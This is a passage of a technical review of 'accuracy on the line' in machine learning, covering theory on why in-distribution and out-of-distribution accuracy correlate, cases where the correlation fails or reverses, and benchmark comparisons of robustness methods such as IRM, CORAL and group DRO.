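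The third kind of break happens when the shape of the noise changes. So far each class has had the same spread in every direction. Suppose instead that one feature has a spread of 1 within each class and another has a spread of 0.1, with class centres at ±1.28 and ±0.128. A classifier that uses only the first feature and one that uses only the second both have 90% accuracy. Now add independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to both features. The spreads become √(1 + 0.25) = 1.12 and √(0.01 + 0.25) = 0.51, so the first classifier falls to 87% and the second to 60%. If the noise had been proportional to each feature's original spread, both would have fallen to 87% and stayed on one line.

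In general, the line holds if the covariance (how much each feature varies and how the features vary together) changes only by a constant factor. If the covariance changes in any other way, some training choices confer effective robustness. Ridge regularisation is one such choice because it penalises large weights, which a classifier needs to exploit features that vary little.

Photographs have this kind of uneven spread. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours, so coarse patterns vary much more between images than fine ones, while plain Gaussian noise disturbs both equally. Miller and colleagues therefore tested the same CIFAR-10 models on two noisy versions of the test images. The linear fit between ID and OOD accuracy had an R² of 0.44 with plain noise and 0.93 with noise that had the same covariance as the CIFAR-10 images. This is the best evidence for the Gaussian model, because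 changing the noise covariance, the property on which the line depends in the model, made the relationship much closer to linear. The fit was still weaker than on CIFAR-10.1, where R² exceeds 0.99.

Covariance also matters in later theory. *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions* (Lee, Moniri and colleagues, 2023) analyses random features regression, in which a fixed random layer transforms the inputs and only the last layer is trained. It derives conditions under which disagreement between two models follows a line across distributions, and its experiments on datasets including CIFAR-10-C and Camelyon17 are consistent with the theory. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) derives a related law for linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a language model's internal activations. Under this law, a probe's OOD performance is a nearly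 linear function of a similarity measure between probes, with an R² of 0.98 when the measure uses the total covariance of the activations and 0.83 when it uses the covariance within classes.

### Models that succeed on the same images

The line can also be derived without assuming anything about the shape of the data. Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, start from the observation that more accurate models rarely misclassify images that less accurate ones get right. They define the dominance probability of a pair of models as the share of images that only the less accurate model gets right. If models with 70% and 80% accuracy made their mistakes independently, this probability would be 0.7 × 0.2 = 14%. Among 66 ImageNet models, it was below 9% for every pair and below 5% for about three quarters of pairs.

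An example with three models shows how this produces a line. Suppose their ID accuracies are 60%, 70% and 80%, and the dominance probability is exactly zero. The images then fall into four groups: 60% that all three models get right, 10% that only the better two get right, 10% that only the best gets right, and 20% that all three get wrong. A shift changes the sizes of these groups. The middle model's lead over the weakest is the size of the second group, and the best model's lead over the middle one is the size of the third. If both groups grow or shrink by a similar factor, the three models stay close to a line.

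Nothing forces the groups to change so evenly. If the first shrinks to 50%, the second grows to 40% and the third disappears, the accuracies become 50%, 90% and 90%, and the middle model lies 20 points above the line through the other two. Mania and Sra therefore add a condition on the shift. Take any three models and any pattern of right and wrong answers among them, except all right and all wrong. The share of images with that pattern must not change too much. Across 274,560 such patterns, they found that the share P on ImageNet and the share Q on ImageNetV2 satisfied

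0.69 · P − 0.005 ≤ Q ≤ 1.38 · P + 0.008

The upper limit also means that the models stay similar after the shift, because a pattern that never occurs on ImageNet can make up at most 0.8% of ImageNetV2. Within these limits, if three perfectly ordered models have accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, the middle one can be at most 5.5 points from the line through the other two. Allowing dominance probabilities of up to 5% raises this maximum to 8.4 points, but moving the line halfway toward the middle model reduces it to 4.2. These small deviations depend on the models being similar. If the three models make independent mistakes, a shift within the same limits can change their accuracies to 64.6%, 57.3% and 82.6%, putting the middle one 16 points below the line.

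The guarantee is much looser than the actual fit. On the probit scale, no ImageNet model was more than 1 point from the line. The guarantee is poor for CIFAR-10.1 because the condition has to allow some rare patterns to become 2.7 times as common. Mania and Sra's analysis also weakens the case for the probit as the true scale. Two joined straight segments on plain percentages fit the ImageNet models almost as well as the probit line does (R² of 0.997 against 0.998), and Mania and Sra suggest that the excellent probit fit may be partly due to chance.

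If models fall on the line because they make similar mistakes, a model that makes unusual mistakes can fall off it. Mania and Sra guessed that this is why CLIP lies above the line on ImageNetV2, but they did not analyse its predictions. They also did not determine whether the similarity between models comes from their training data, their design or something else.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language models, too, often choose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that similarity between models rises with capability, even after correcting for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Harder questions explain little of the rise, and a different architecture may not be enough to reverse it. These results make Mania and Sra's premise more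 plausible for text, but testing their whole argument would also require measuring how the patterns of right and wrong answers change under a shift.

### When theory predicts no line or a falling one

The line often rises even though a spurious feature can raise ID accuracy and lower OOD accuracy. A small extension of the Gaussian model shows why. In this extension, every image has a core feature with class centres at ±1 and a spurious feature with class centres at ±0.5, both with a spread of 1. Classifier A uses only the core feature. Classifier B also uses the spurious feature, with half the weight. The core feature stays the same in every test.

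| Spurious feature in the test data | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 84.1% | 86.8% |
| Half as predictive (centres at ±0.25) | 84.1% | 84.3% |
| Not predictive | 84.1% | 81.4% |
| Reversed | 84.1% | 74.9% |

B classifies better than A in distribution, and still does marginally better when the spurious feature loses half its strength. A is better once the feature has lost more than about 53% of its strength. Models that use spurious features will therefore score higher than models that don't on a benchmark whose shift weakens those features only moderately.

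In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) use this to criticise the benchmarks. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal a model's reliance on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. Most of the leading OOD datasets they audited have the line. They conclude that these datasets are misspecified, or unsuited to testing robustness to spurious correlations, and that the line is an artefact of choosing them. To find better tests, they recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change the correlations in the data.

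Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that was trained to detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays but learned to rely on chest tubes, which doctors insert after making the diagnosis. Such a model could miss collapsed lungs in patients who haven't been treated yet. A benchmark would not expose this problem if most of its patients with collapsed lungs already had tubes.

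The theory does not show that the line is an artefact. A benchmark can be a poor test for spurious features and still measure a real loss of accuracy, as ImageNetV2 probably does. How often shifts outside benchmarks turn a helpful cue into a harmful one can only be determined empirically.

Wrong labels in the training data can also make the line slope downward. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) study classifiers that fit their training data perfectly, including the examples with incorrect labels. The features that determine the true label can't account for those examples, so the classifier has to memorise them using features irrelevant to the task, called nuisance features. This does limited damage in distribution because the contributions of the nuisance features largely cancel. If a shift moves many of these features at once in the direction opposite to their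 weights, the small effects add up.

Their theorem covers linear classifiers and shifts that leave the relevant features alone. For an image that the classifier assigns to class +1, the probability that the shift flips the answer is at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where

Γ = m(τg − C/m)² / (2s²M²)

Here m is the number of nuisance features that the classifier uses, and τ and M are the smallest and largest sizes of their weights. The average push against those weights is g, the spread of the shift is s, and C is the largest value of the classifier's weighted sum on any image. The theorem requires that C not exceed τgm. With invented values of τ = M = 0.1, g = 0.5, s = 1 and C = 2, it guarantees that at least 22% of shifts flip the answer when the classifier uses 50 nuisance features, and at least 98.9% when it uses 100.

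More training data can lower OOD accuracy when some labels are wrong. At a fixed rate of labelling errors, a larger dataset contains more wrong labels, and the classifier uses more nuisance features to memorise them. Sanyal and colleagues simulated data with one relevant feature, 299 nuisance features and 20% wrong labels. As the dataset grew, ID accuracy rose and OOD accuracy fell, whereas both rose when all the labels were correct.

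They found the same reversal in images. They coloured the handwritten digits in MNIST so that colour partly predicted the label, then weakened this correlation in the test data. The line sloped upward when few training labels were wrong and downward when many were. They also trained more than 400 models on a version of FMoW in which the region of the world partly predicted the label, and corrupted labels with probability 0.5. The line sloped downward among models that fitted every corrupted label, but upward among those that did not quite fit them all and among models trained on clean labels. Spurious correlation alone therefore did not reverse the line in these experiments, which is consistent with the table above, since a weakened cue can still help.

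It is uncertain how often this result applies in practice. Corrupting half of all labels is extreme, and early stopping (ending training before a perfect fit) was among the measures that preserved a rising line. The result also depends on the direction of the shift. In the simulations, the line fell clearly only when the shift was within about 45 degrees of the direction that hurts the classifier most, and it rose again as the angle approached 90 degrees. Random directions in 300 dimensions are usually within 7 degrees of a right angle, which is why the Gaussian model gives a rising line, although Sanyal and colleagues argue that an exact right angle is very unlikely. A harmful shift therefore needs something that ties it to what the model has learned, such as spurious features.

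Recent theory explains why models pick up such features so readily. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a neural network trained on data whose real signal is an XOR of two features, so neither feature is predictive alone. When a simpler spurious feature is also present, training favours it, and the network fails to learn the XOR from an amount of data that would otherwise be enough. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) relates how much spurious correlation a regression model has learned to a lower bound on its OOD loss, and the two follow a similar trend in its experiments.

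### Gaps between the models and real data

The Gaussian model cannot yet predict a real line before anyone tests classifiers on the new data, because nobody knows how to measure α and γ in a set of photographs. Researchers instead read the slope off the fitted line. The model also has only two classes, so its line passes through 50% on both axes, the accuracy of random guessing, while lines fitted to real data need an intercept. This mismatch may be harmless, since the agreement line that Baek and colleagues fitted for CIFAR-10.1 gives 9.6% OOD accuracy at 10% ID accuracy, almost exactly the level of random guessing for ten classes.

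It is harder to explain which shifts produce a line. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not explain why the line is precise for CIFAR-10.2, CINIC-10 and simulated fog but not for plain noise. Each synthetic alteration also gives a straighter line on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, for unknown reasons. Miller and colleagues suggest classifying shifts by the process that generates them, but leave this to future work.

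Text is even further from the Gaussian model. Moving from Wikipedia passages to Amazon reviews changes the vocabulary, the style and the questions people ask, and it is not obvious what a random direction or a constant spread would mean for such a change. Mania and Sra's argument is easier to apply to text because it relies only on a record of which answers were right. They checked its conditions on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but not on question answering, where the lines are also close to straight.

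## Searches for cases where the line fails

Camelyon17, the tumour dataset, is the clearest exception that Miller and colleagues found. Among models with 95% ID accuracy, accuracy on slides from the new hospital ranged from about 50% to 95%. A hospital that chose among these models by ID accuracy could end up with one that performs about as well as guessing.

The spread remained after Miller and colleagues averaged each model over ten training runs, so random variation between runs doesn't explain it. Pretraining on ImageNet did not make the two accuracies more closely related. Strong data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the images) reduced the spread considerably but did not remove it.

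Some of the scatter may come from repetitive test data. Many tissue patches come from the same slide and share its staining, so a model that is inaccurate on one stain misclassifies many patches. With 10,000 independent images, the standard error of an 80% accuracy is 0.4 percentage points. If the 10,000 patches carry only as much information as 50 independent images, the standard error is 5.7 points. Miller and colleagues tested this idea on CIFAR-10 by generating many similar versions of a small set of images. Repetition in the test set increased the variation in OOD accuracy much more than repetition in the training set did.

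### Four patterns in 172 pairs of datasets

To find out how unusual Camelyon17 is, Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks and tested them on 172 pairs of ID and OOD datasets. The networks had nine different architectures, all pretrained on ImageNet. The datasets included PACS, which has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object, and Terra Incognita, which has photographs of animals from camera traps in different places. Plots of OOD against ID accuracy showed four typical patterns:

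- **A rising line.** OOD accuracy follows ID accuracy, as in the earlier surveys. Wenzel and colleagues saw this only on some pairs and do not consider it typical.
- **A vertical line.** Models have almost the same ID accuracy, usually near 100%, but very different OOD accuracy. This suggests underspecification, meaning that the training data allow several solutions that work equally well in distribution, and training has no reason to prefer the one that also works elsewhere.
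- **A flat line near zero OOD accuracy.** Nothing that the models learned carries over, so a better ID score brings no benefit.
- **No clear trend.** The models form a cloud, and ID accuracy says almost nothing about OOD accuracy.

A vertical line could also mean that the ID test is too easy to separate good models from bad ones. Wenzel and colleagues doubt this. If it were true, the same architectures should have done best out of distribution on every dataset, but their ranking seemed largely random.

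They never saw higher ID accuracy go with lower OOD accuracy, so they still recommend maximising ID accuracy. It predicted OOD accuracy better than any other measure taken on ID data, though accuracy on a different OOD dataset was an even better predictor. They accept that trade-offs between ID and OOD accuracy may exist, but suspect these are uncommon in test sets not designed to be adversarial.

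Averaging over many datasets hides most of this variety and makes accuracy appear to be on the line. The DeiT architecture had the lowest average error both in distribution (10.1%) and out of distribution (36.4%), DenseNet had the highest (14.5% and 44.3%), and the other seven architectures lay between them in nearly the same order on both measures.

### Models trained to differ

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, suspected that the surveys had found no falling lines because they had not included the models that would reveal them. They took ten DenseNet networks that the creators of Camelyon17 had trained from different random seeds. They froze all but the last layer of each network and retrained that layer from scratch with ten new seeds, for one to ten epochs (passes through the training data) each, which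 gave 1,000 ordinary models.

They then repeated the retraining with 24 last layers at a time and a loss that forces them to differ:

L = L_classification + λ · Σₓ Σ_{i<j} ∇ₕgᵢ(h) · ∇ₕgⱼ(h)

Here h is the list of features that the frozen network computes for image x, and gᵢ(h) is the score that classifier i gives to its top-scoring class. The gradient ∇ₕgᵢ(h) measures how strongly each feature affects this score. For a linear classifier, it is the list of weights for that class. If two classifiers both have weights (1, 0), the dot product of their gradients is 1, and the loss penalises them for relying on the same feature. If one has weights (1, 0) and the other (0, 1), the dot product is 0. Teney and colleagues set λ to 10 because it gave a wide range of ID accuracies.

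Among the ordinary models, nearly all of the ten networks showed a falling trend across epochs. The differences in ID accuracy were so small that the trend was often visible only in enlarged plots. The models trained to differ covered a much wider range of ID accuracy, which made the trend obvious. In several plots, OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy, then peaked and fell.

Teney and colleagues showed how a survey could miss this falling trend. They kept only the ordinary models with ten epochs of retraining, put all ten networks in one plot, and got a vertical line like the one Wenzel and colleagues had reported. The ten networks differ so much in OOD accuracy that pooling them hides the small falling trend within each.

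This is a reasonable criticism of Wenzel and colleagues, who used only four combinations of learning rate and training time, chosen partly because they included the best-performing models. It applies less well to Miller and colleagues, who tested CIFAR-10 networks after every epoch and included many weak classifiers, but still found a precise rising line. Sampling more varied models therefore reveals a falling trend only under some shifts.

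The 24,000 models were trained to differ, so they can't be used to estimate how often ordinary training produces falling trends. Teney and colleagues provide better evidence from five other datasets, on which they used only well-known training methods, with ten seeds each, and recorded both accuracies after every epoch. They report inverse correlations, to different extents, on four of the five.

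| Dataset | OOD test | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Abstracts of scientific papers | Another period | Clear trade-off |
| Waterbirds (composite images of birds on land or water) | Link between bird and background reversed | Clear trade-off |
| CivilComments (toxic and harmless online comments) | Worst-scoring group of comments | Trade-off after full fine-tuning, minimal when only the last layer is trained |
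| Yearbook portraits | Another period | Mostly rising, with a small trade-off among the best models |
| Hospital readmissions | Another period | Mostly rising |

Four out of five overestimates how common such trade-offs are. The creators of Waterbirds reversed the background on purpose, and the CivilComments score counts only the group on which a model does worst. The abstracts are the best example of a natural shift with a clear trade-off. Some of the training methods used on them deliberately rebalance the classes, which can lower ID accuracy, but the trade-off also appeared within single methods. Teney and colleagues say the frequency is difficult to estimate.

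Ordinary training can therefore produce a falling trend, but in these experiments it was often slight or limited to the later epochs. Even a slight trend matters to someone deciding when to stop training, because the epoch with the best ID accuracy may not have the best OOD accuracy. Teney and colleagues note that methods using extra knowledge about the Camelyon17 task have exceeded both the best ID and the best OOD accuracy from their own experiments, so the trade-off is not a fixed property of the dataset.

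### Falling trends hidden inside a rising one

A rising line for a whole test set could also conceal a group of images on which better models do worse. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a method called OODSelect to search for such groups. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which OOD examples each model classified correctly. OODSelect then looks for a subset of S examples on which accuracy is as negatively correlated with ID accuracy as possible:

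minimise corr(acc_ID, acc_s) + λ(S − Σ sⱼ)²

Each example j has a weight sⱼ between 0 and 1 that determines how far it belongs to the subset. The correlation across models is between ID accuracy and accuracy on the subset, both on the probit scale. The second term keeps the size of the subset close to S. Trying every subset would take far too long, so the method adjusts all the weights by gradient descent.

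The most striking result comes from models trained to decide whether a chest X-ray showed any abnormality. They were trained on four X-ray datasets and tested on 71,433 images from a fifth, MIMIC-CXR, which comes from a single institution. The correlation between ID and OOD accuracy was 0.86 across all of these images, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000, about three quarters of them.

The table shows the largest subset on which Salaudeen and colleagues found a correlation of −0.3 or lower. The numbers above come from a plot, and their full table of results gives slightly different values for the X-rays.

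| OOD test data | Correlation on all examples | Size of subset | Share of all examples | Correlation on subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.85 | 55,000 | 77% | −0.46 |
| CivilComments | 0.98 | 25,000 | 47% | −0.96 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 60,000 | 41% | −0.62 |
| Terra Incognita, new location | 0.89 | 1,500 | 25% | −0.40 |
| PACS, sketches | 0.81 | 250 | 6% | −0.30 |

In Terra Incognita, the selected images included partly hidden bobcats and infrared photographs, while the excluded ones looked more like the training data, with bobcats centred and in daylight. PACS has almost no hidden negative trend. Even a selection of 250 sketches gave only a weak negative correlation, and with 750 there was none.

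Accuracy can fall on three quarters of the X-rays and still rise on the whole set if the gain on the remaining quarter is large enough. Suppose a better model scores 2 points lower than a weaker one on the subset and 10 points higher on the other images. Its overall accuracy is then higher by 0.77 × (−2) + 0.23 × 10 ≈ 0.8 points. A correlation measures how consistently accuracy falls, not by how much, so −0.60 could reflect a small loss or a large one.

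#### Does the search create what it finds?

An obvious objection is that the trend can be reversed by choosing the right subset of images. For any two models, the weaker one will be more accurate on the images that only it gets right.

Salaudeen and colleagues' best reply is that they used different models for the search and the final measurement. They selected images with 60% of the models, chose settings with another 20% and calculated the reported correlations on the last 20%. A subset that reversed the trend only because of particular models' chance mistakes would not have reversed it for new models. The reversal was weaker but still present when the selection and test models came from different architecture families.

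They also compared OODSelect with two simpler ways to choose images. Random subsets of the X-rays kept a correlation of about 0.84 at most sizes, so taking fewer images does not by itself reverse the trend. The other method chose the images that models most often misclassified, to test whether OODSelect had just collected difficult or mislabelled images. With 50,000 X-rays, this method gave a correlation of 0.80, compared with −0.83 for OODSelect. This control is less informative for the smallest subsets, where its correlation was exactly zero, probably because almost every model got all of those images wrong, which leaves no differences to correlate.

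The search had also not simply selected X-rays from one of the two classes. Images without any abnormality made up 39% of the subset and 38% of the full set. A category of conditions affecting the lining of the lungs was somewhat more common in the subset (68% against 61%). The proportions of sexes, races and images with medical devices also differed between the two sets.

These replies show that the models share systematic mistakes, but not that a doctor could recognise the selected X-rays as a group in advance. Salaudeen and colleagues tested the selection on held-out models but not on held-out images. OODSelect gives no rule for deciding whether a new X-ray belongs to the subset, and when they had AI models describe the subsets of other datasets in words, the results were inconsistent. A stronger test would define the group by visible characteristics, collect new X-rays that fit the definition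 and check whether better models do worse on them too.

The cause is also uncertain. Salaudeen and colleagues blame spurious features, which can in theory make the line slope downward. But X-ray collections also differ in their annotation guidelines, and a model that learns one collection's guidelines better may disagree more often with labels made under another's. In either case, the problem seems to depend on the training data. Vision-language models used zero-shot had a correlation of 0.94 on the selected X-rays, so the downward trend does not hold for every kind of model. Salaudeen and colleagues warn that this does not prove robustness, because these models may have seen all of the datasets during training, or none of them.

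On Camelyon17, the result depends heavily on the choice of models. Miller and colleagues found no precise trend, whereas Salaudeen and colleagues report a correlation of 0.80 for one new hospital and 0.99 for another. The rank correlations are lower, at 0.48 and 0.81, so a minority of very weak models may account for much of the apparent line.

### Tables of data

The line is often weak for tabular data, such as census records, where each row describes a person or event and each column a characteristic. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, attribute this to concept shift, in which the relation between inputs and labels changes, rather than covariate shift, in which only the mix of inputs changes. For example, two people with the same education and occupation may have different chances of earning over $50,000 if one lives in California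 and the other in Puerto Rico.

Concept shifts should be less common in image recognition, because people usually assign the label by looking at the same picture the model receives. A census record, by contrast, omits much of what determines a person's income, such as the local economy, and these factors vary between places.

To separate the two kinds of shift, Liu and colleagues compared people whose recorded characteristics occur in both places. Their method weights each profile x by

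s(x) ∝ p(x) · q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

where p(x) and q(x) are its frequencies in the source and the target. A profile that is common in both places gets a high weight, and one that is missing from either gets none. If a model does worse in the target even on this shared mix of profiles, the relation between characteristics and outcomes must have changed. The method attributes the rest of the drop to the change in the mix.

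Liu and colleagues trained 22 kinds of model with 200 settings each. The table gives their results for seven shifts, including how much of the accuracy drop they attribute to concept shift.

| Task | Shift | Drop in accuracy (points) | Due to concept shift | R² of linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Younger to older Californians (artificial) | 11.2 | 0% | 0.841 |
| Public health insurance | 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.749 |
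| Taxi journeys | New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.511 |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.379 |
| Moving home | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.371 |
| Income | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.191 |
| Traffic accidents | California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.038 |

The two shifts with little or no concept shift have the best linear fits, but the relationship is otherwise loose. The taxi data have the largest share of concept shift but a better fit than four other shifts. The traffic accident data show almost no linear trend, although concept shift accounts for only 60% of the drop. Seven shifts are also too few to establish a rule, especially since Liu and colleagues had to construct the clearest covariate shift by changing the proportions of age groups.

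They did so because natural examples were scarce. In 87% of the 169 source-target pairs with a drop of more than 8 points, concept shift accounted for over half of the drop. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023; revised 2025), a version of this research, expanded the collection to eight datasets and 172 pairs, and concept shifts were still the most common kind.

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) reports a linear trend between ID and OOD accuracy on other tabular data, covering 15 tasks from areas such as finance, education and healthcare. The two benchmarks use different tasks and shifts, so their results don't necessarily conflict, but the linear trend doesn't fail simply because data are tabular.

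*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) points out that the usual measure of concept shift is ill-defined when the source and target do not cover the same inputs. For example, if a certain combination of job, age and education occurs only in Puerto Rico, data from California can't show whether its relation to income has changed.

### Which shifts keep the line

Teney and colleagues suggest ordering the patterns by the size of the shift, with rising lines under mild shifts and falling or flat ones under severe shifts. This ordering fits the extremes, but the drop in accuracy poorly predicts whether the line will hold. Moving from California to Puerto Rico lowers the income models' accuracy by 10.3 points, and the line is very weak (R² of 0.19). ImageNetV2 lowers the accuracy of ImageNet models by at least as much, but its line is almost perfect.

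Whether the line holds seems to depend on whether what the models learned still applies after the shift. The line is most reliable when the labels keep their meaning and the cues that helped in training still help, even if they help less. This is probably true of rebuilt test sets such as ImageNetV2, new satellite images and the artificial change in age among Californians. The line tends to weaken when the same input should get a different label, or when models with equal ID accuracy rely on different cues and the shift affects only some of those cues, as new stains and some kinds of image noise may do. The line usually slopes clearly downward only when a cue becomes misleading, like the backgrounds in Waterbirds.

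A change in the mix of groups is not enough to cause these failures. Yu and colleagues' label-free accuracy estimates had failed on groups defined by a spurious feature, but they also tried five of the methods separately on each object category of PACS. These categories are subgroups too, but without a strong spurious correlation. The agreement method ranked the models well in nearly every category, with rank correlations between 0.68 and 0.92.

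Results on language tasks fit the same explanation. Teney and colleagues re-examined published results and found that ID and OOD performance were inversely related on three tests of whether one sentence follows from another. The training data for this task are known to contain misleading shortcuts. In their own question-answering experiments, where the shifts were milder, the correlation was positive.

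Researchers can rarely tell in advance which cues a model has learned or whether those cues will mislead it in a new place. The practical alternative is to label some data from the place where the model will be used. Liu and colleagues found that even a small sample of such data helped considerably.

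## Comparisons of techniques designed for robustness

Labelled data from the place of use are often unavailable, so researchers have developed many techniques intended to make models robust without them. Most belong to one of four families:

- Adversarial training changes each training image slightly, in whatever way most increases the model's loss, and trains the model to classify the changed image correctly.
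- Data augmentation includes methods such as AugMix, which randomly combines simple alterations like shifting an image and reducing its number of colours.
- Invariance methods use training data from several sources, called domains, and look for features that are stable across them. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) seeks features for which the same simple classifier is best in every domain. Domain-adversarial training (DANN) trains a second network to guess an image's domain from its features, and adjusts the features until the guesses fail. CORAL penalises differences between domains in the mean and covariance of the features.
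- Worst-group training, or group DRO, minimises the loss on whichever group of training examples has the highest loss, instead of the average loss.

### 204 ImageNet models

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, producing a billion predictions, to find out how robustness techniques perform under natural shifts. They describe 78 standard models, 86 with a robustness technique and 30 trained on substantially more data than the usual ImageNet set. These groups add up to 194, ten fewer than the stated total. The techniques were mainly adversarial training and data augmentation, and none of the models used invariance methods or worst-group training.

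On ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and two collections of single video frames, the techniques gave little or no effective robustness. A few augmentation methods and adversarially trained models were above the line on one of the video collections, YTBB-Robust. The line fits worst there (r² of 0.83, against 1.00 on ImageNetV2), probably because the categories match ImageNet's poorly.

Adversarial training had a clearer effect on a different video test. Taori and colleagues counted a model as correct on a frame only if it also correctly classified up to ten frames on either side, which look almost identical to a person. Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one video dataset and 4.9 on the other, meaning they did better on this test than expected of ordinary models with the same accuracy on single frames. But the adversarially trained ResNet-50s had such low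 accuracy on single frames that they still did worse on this test than ordinary ResNet-50s, by an average of 8.5 and 0.7 points.

Robustness to synthetic shifts was a poor predictor of robustness on ImageNetV2. Among the non-standard models, robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with robustness to image corruptions, such as noise and blur, and −0.05 with robustness to adversarial attacks. Robustness to some individual corruptions, such as changes in brightness, predicted natural robustness better than average robustness across all corruptions did, but training on images with altered brightness did not make models substantially more robust to the natural shifts.

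Among models more accurate on ImageNet than the ResNet-50 that ImageNet-A's creators used to select its images, each additional point of ImageNet accuracy came with at least 8 additional points on ImageNet-A. A technique that slightly improves ImageNet accuracy will therefore appear to greatly improve robustness, unless the comparison corrects for the difference in ImageNet accuracy.

Training on more data was the main exception to these disappointing results, though the gains were small and uneven. The table gives examples from models with over 76% ImageNet accuracy.

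| Model | Additional training data | Effective robustness (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet images from 11,000 classes | 2.1 |
| ResNeXt | 1 billion Instagram images | 1.5 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 300 million images collected by Google | 1.1 |
| ResNet-101 | The same 300 million images | −0.23 |

EfficientNet-L2 dropped 7.5 points on ImageNetV2 instead of the expected 8.6. The last two models used the same collection of images and had different results, so the number of images can't be all that matters. They also differed in architecture and training method, and a comparison of existing models can't separate these factors.

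Taori and colleagues varied the amount of training data by training some models on between a half and a thirty-second of the images in each ImageNet class, and others on 500, 250 or 125 of the classes. Accuracy changed, but effective robustness on ImageNetV2 did not. These experiments only removed ImageNet images, so they could not test the effect of adding images from elsewhere.

### Standard training matches the specialised methods

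*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) tested the invariance methods missing from this collection in a set of experiments called DomainBed. By then, many papers had reported that such methods beat standard training, but they used different networks, datasets and tuning procedures. Some did not explain how they had chosen their settings, and may have used the test data to choose them.

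Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz gave standard training and eight specialised methods the same conditions. They used seven datasets with several domains each, such as the photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of PACS. For each test, they hid one domain and trained on the others. Every method got 20 random combinations of settings, and three different rules for choosing among them:

- highest accuracy on held-out images from the training domains
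- highest average accuracy when each training domain in turn is left out of training
- highest accuracy on held-out images from the test domain, which a real user wouldn't have

They repeated the whole study three times with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in total. The table shows average accuracy on the hidden domains, in per cent. MMD is similar to CORAL but uses a different measure of how much the features differ between domains.

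| Method | Chosen on training domains | Chosen on left-out domains | Chosen on test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 |
| MMD | 66.8 | 64.7 | 69.4 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |
| DANN | 66.4 | 61.2 | 68.2 |
| Group DRO | 65.5 | 61.8 | 68.4 |

No method beat standard training by more than one point on average under any of the rules. Standard training also outperformed the best published results on the four datasets where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz made the comparison. On PACS, for instance, it reached 85.7%, against 84.5% for the best published specialised method. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute this to a larger network, stronger data augmentation and careful tuning, all of which improve ordinary accuracy too. They don't claim to have refuted the earlier papers, since some of the specialised methods might also improve with the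 same changes.

IRM had one large success that the averages don't show. It came on Colored MNIST, a set of coloured digits in which the relation between image and label changes from one domain to the next. With the settings that worked best on the test domain, IRM scored 70.2% and standard training 58.5%, but both scored about 52% when the settings were chosen on the training domains. IRM can evidently help with this kind of shift, but validation images from the training domains probably favour settings that exploit the misleading colours. This is why Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz regard a method as incomplete unless it comes with a rule for choosing its settings.

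*Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) proposes another reason for the poor results. Many of the methods minimise

average training loss + λ · penalty

where the penalty measures, for example, how much the features differ between domains, and λ is its weight. Reducing the penalty may increase the training loss. A method could then succeed in narrowing the gap between ID and OOD accuracy and still lower both. The proposed remedy is to reduce the penalty only among models that already have the lowest possible training loss, and the experiments support this explanation.

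### Results on WILDS

DomainBed's datasets mostly test generalisation between styles of picture. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz doubted that this was realistic, since someone who wanted to classify cartoons would simply label a few. Results were similar on the WILDS datasets, which are closer to actual uses. Koh and colleagues tested CORAL, IRM and group DRO, and none generally improved on standard training. The table shows four of the ten datasets.

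| Dataset and score | Standard training | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, F1 averaged over species | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Camelyon17, accuracy | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| FMoW, accuracy in worst region | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| CivilComments, accuracy on worst group | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |

The exception is CivilComments, which tests accuracy on groups of comments that are rare in the training data. All three methods, as Koh and colleagues implemented them, gave these groups more weight. CORAL and IRM improved accuracy because of this reweighting, not because they are designed to find stable features. In most of the other datasets, the test data come from places or sources absent from training, so there is no rare group to reweight.

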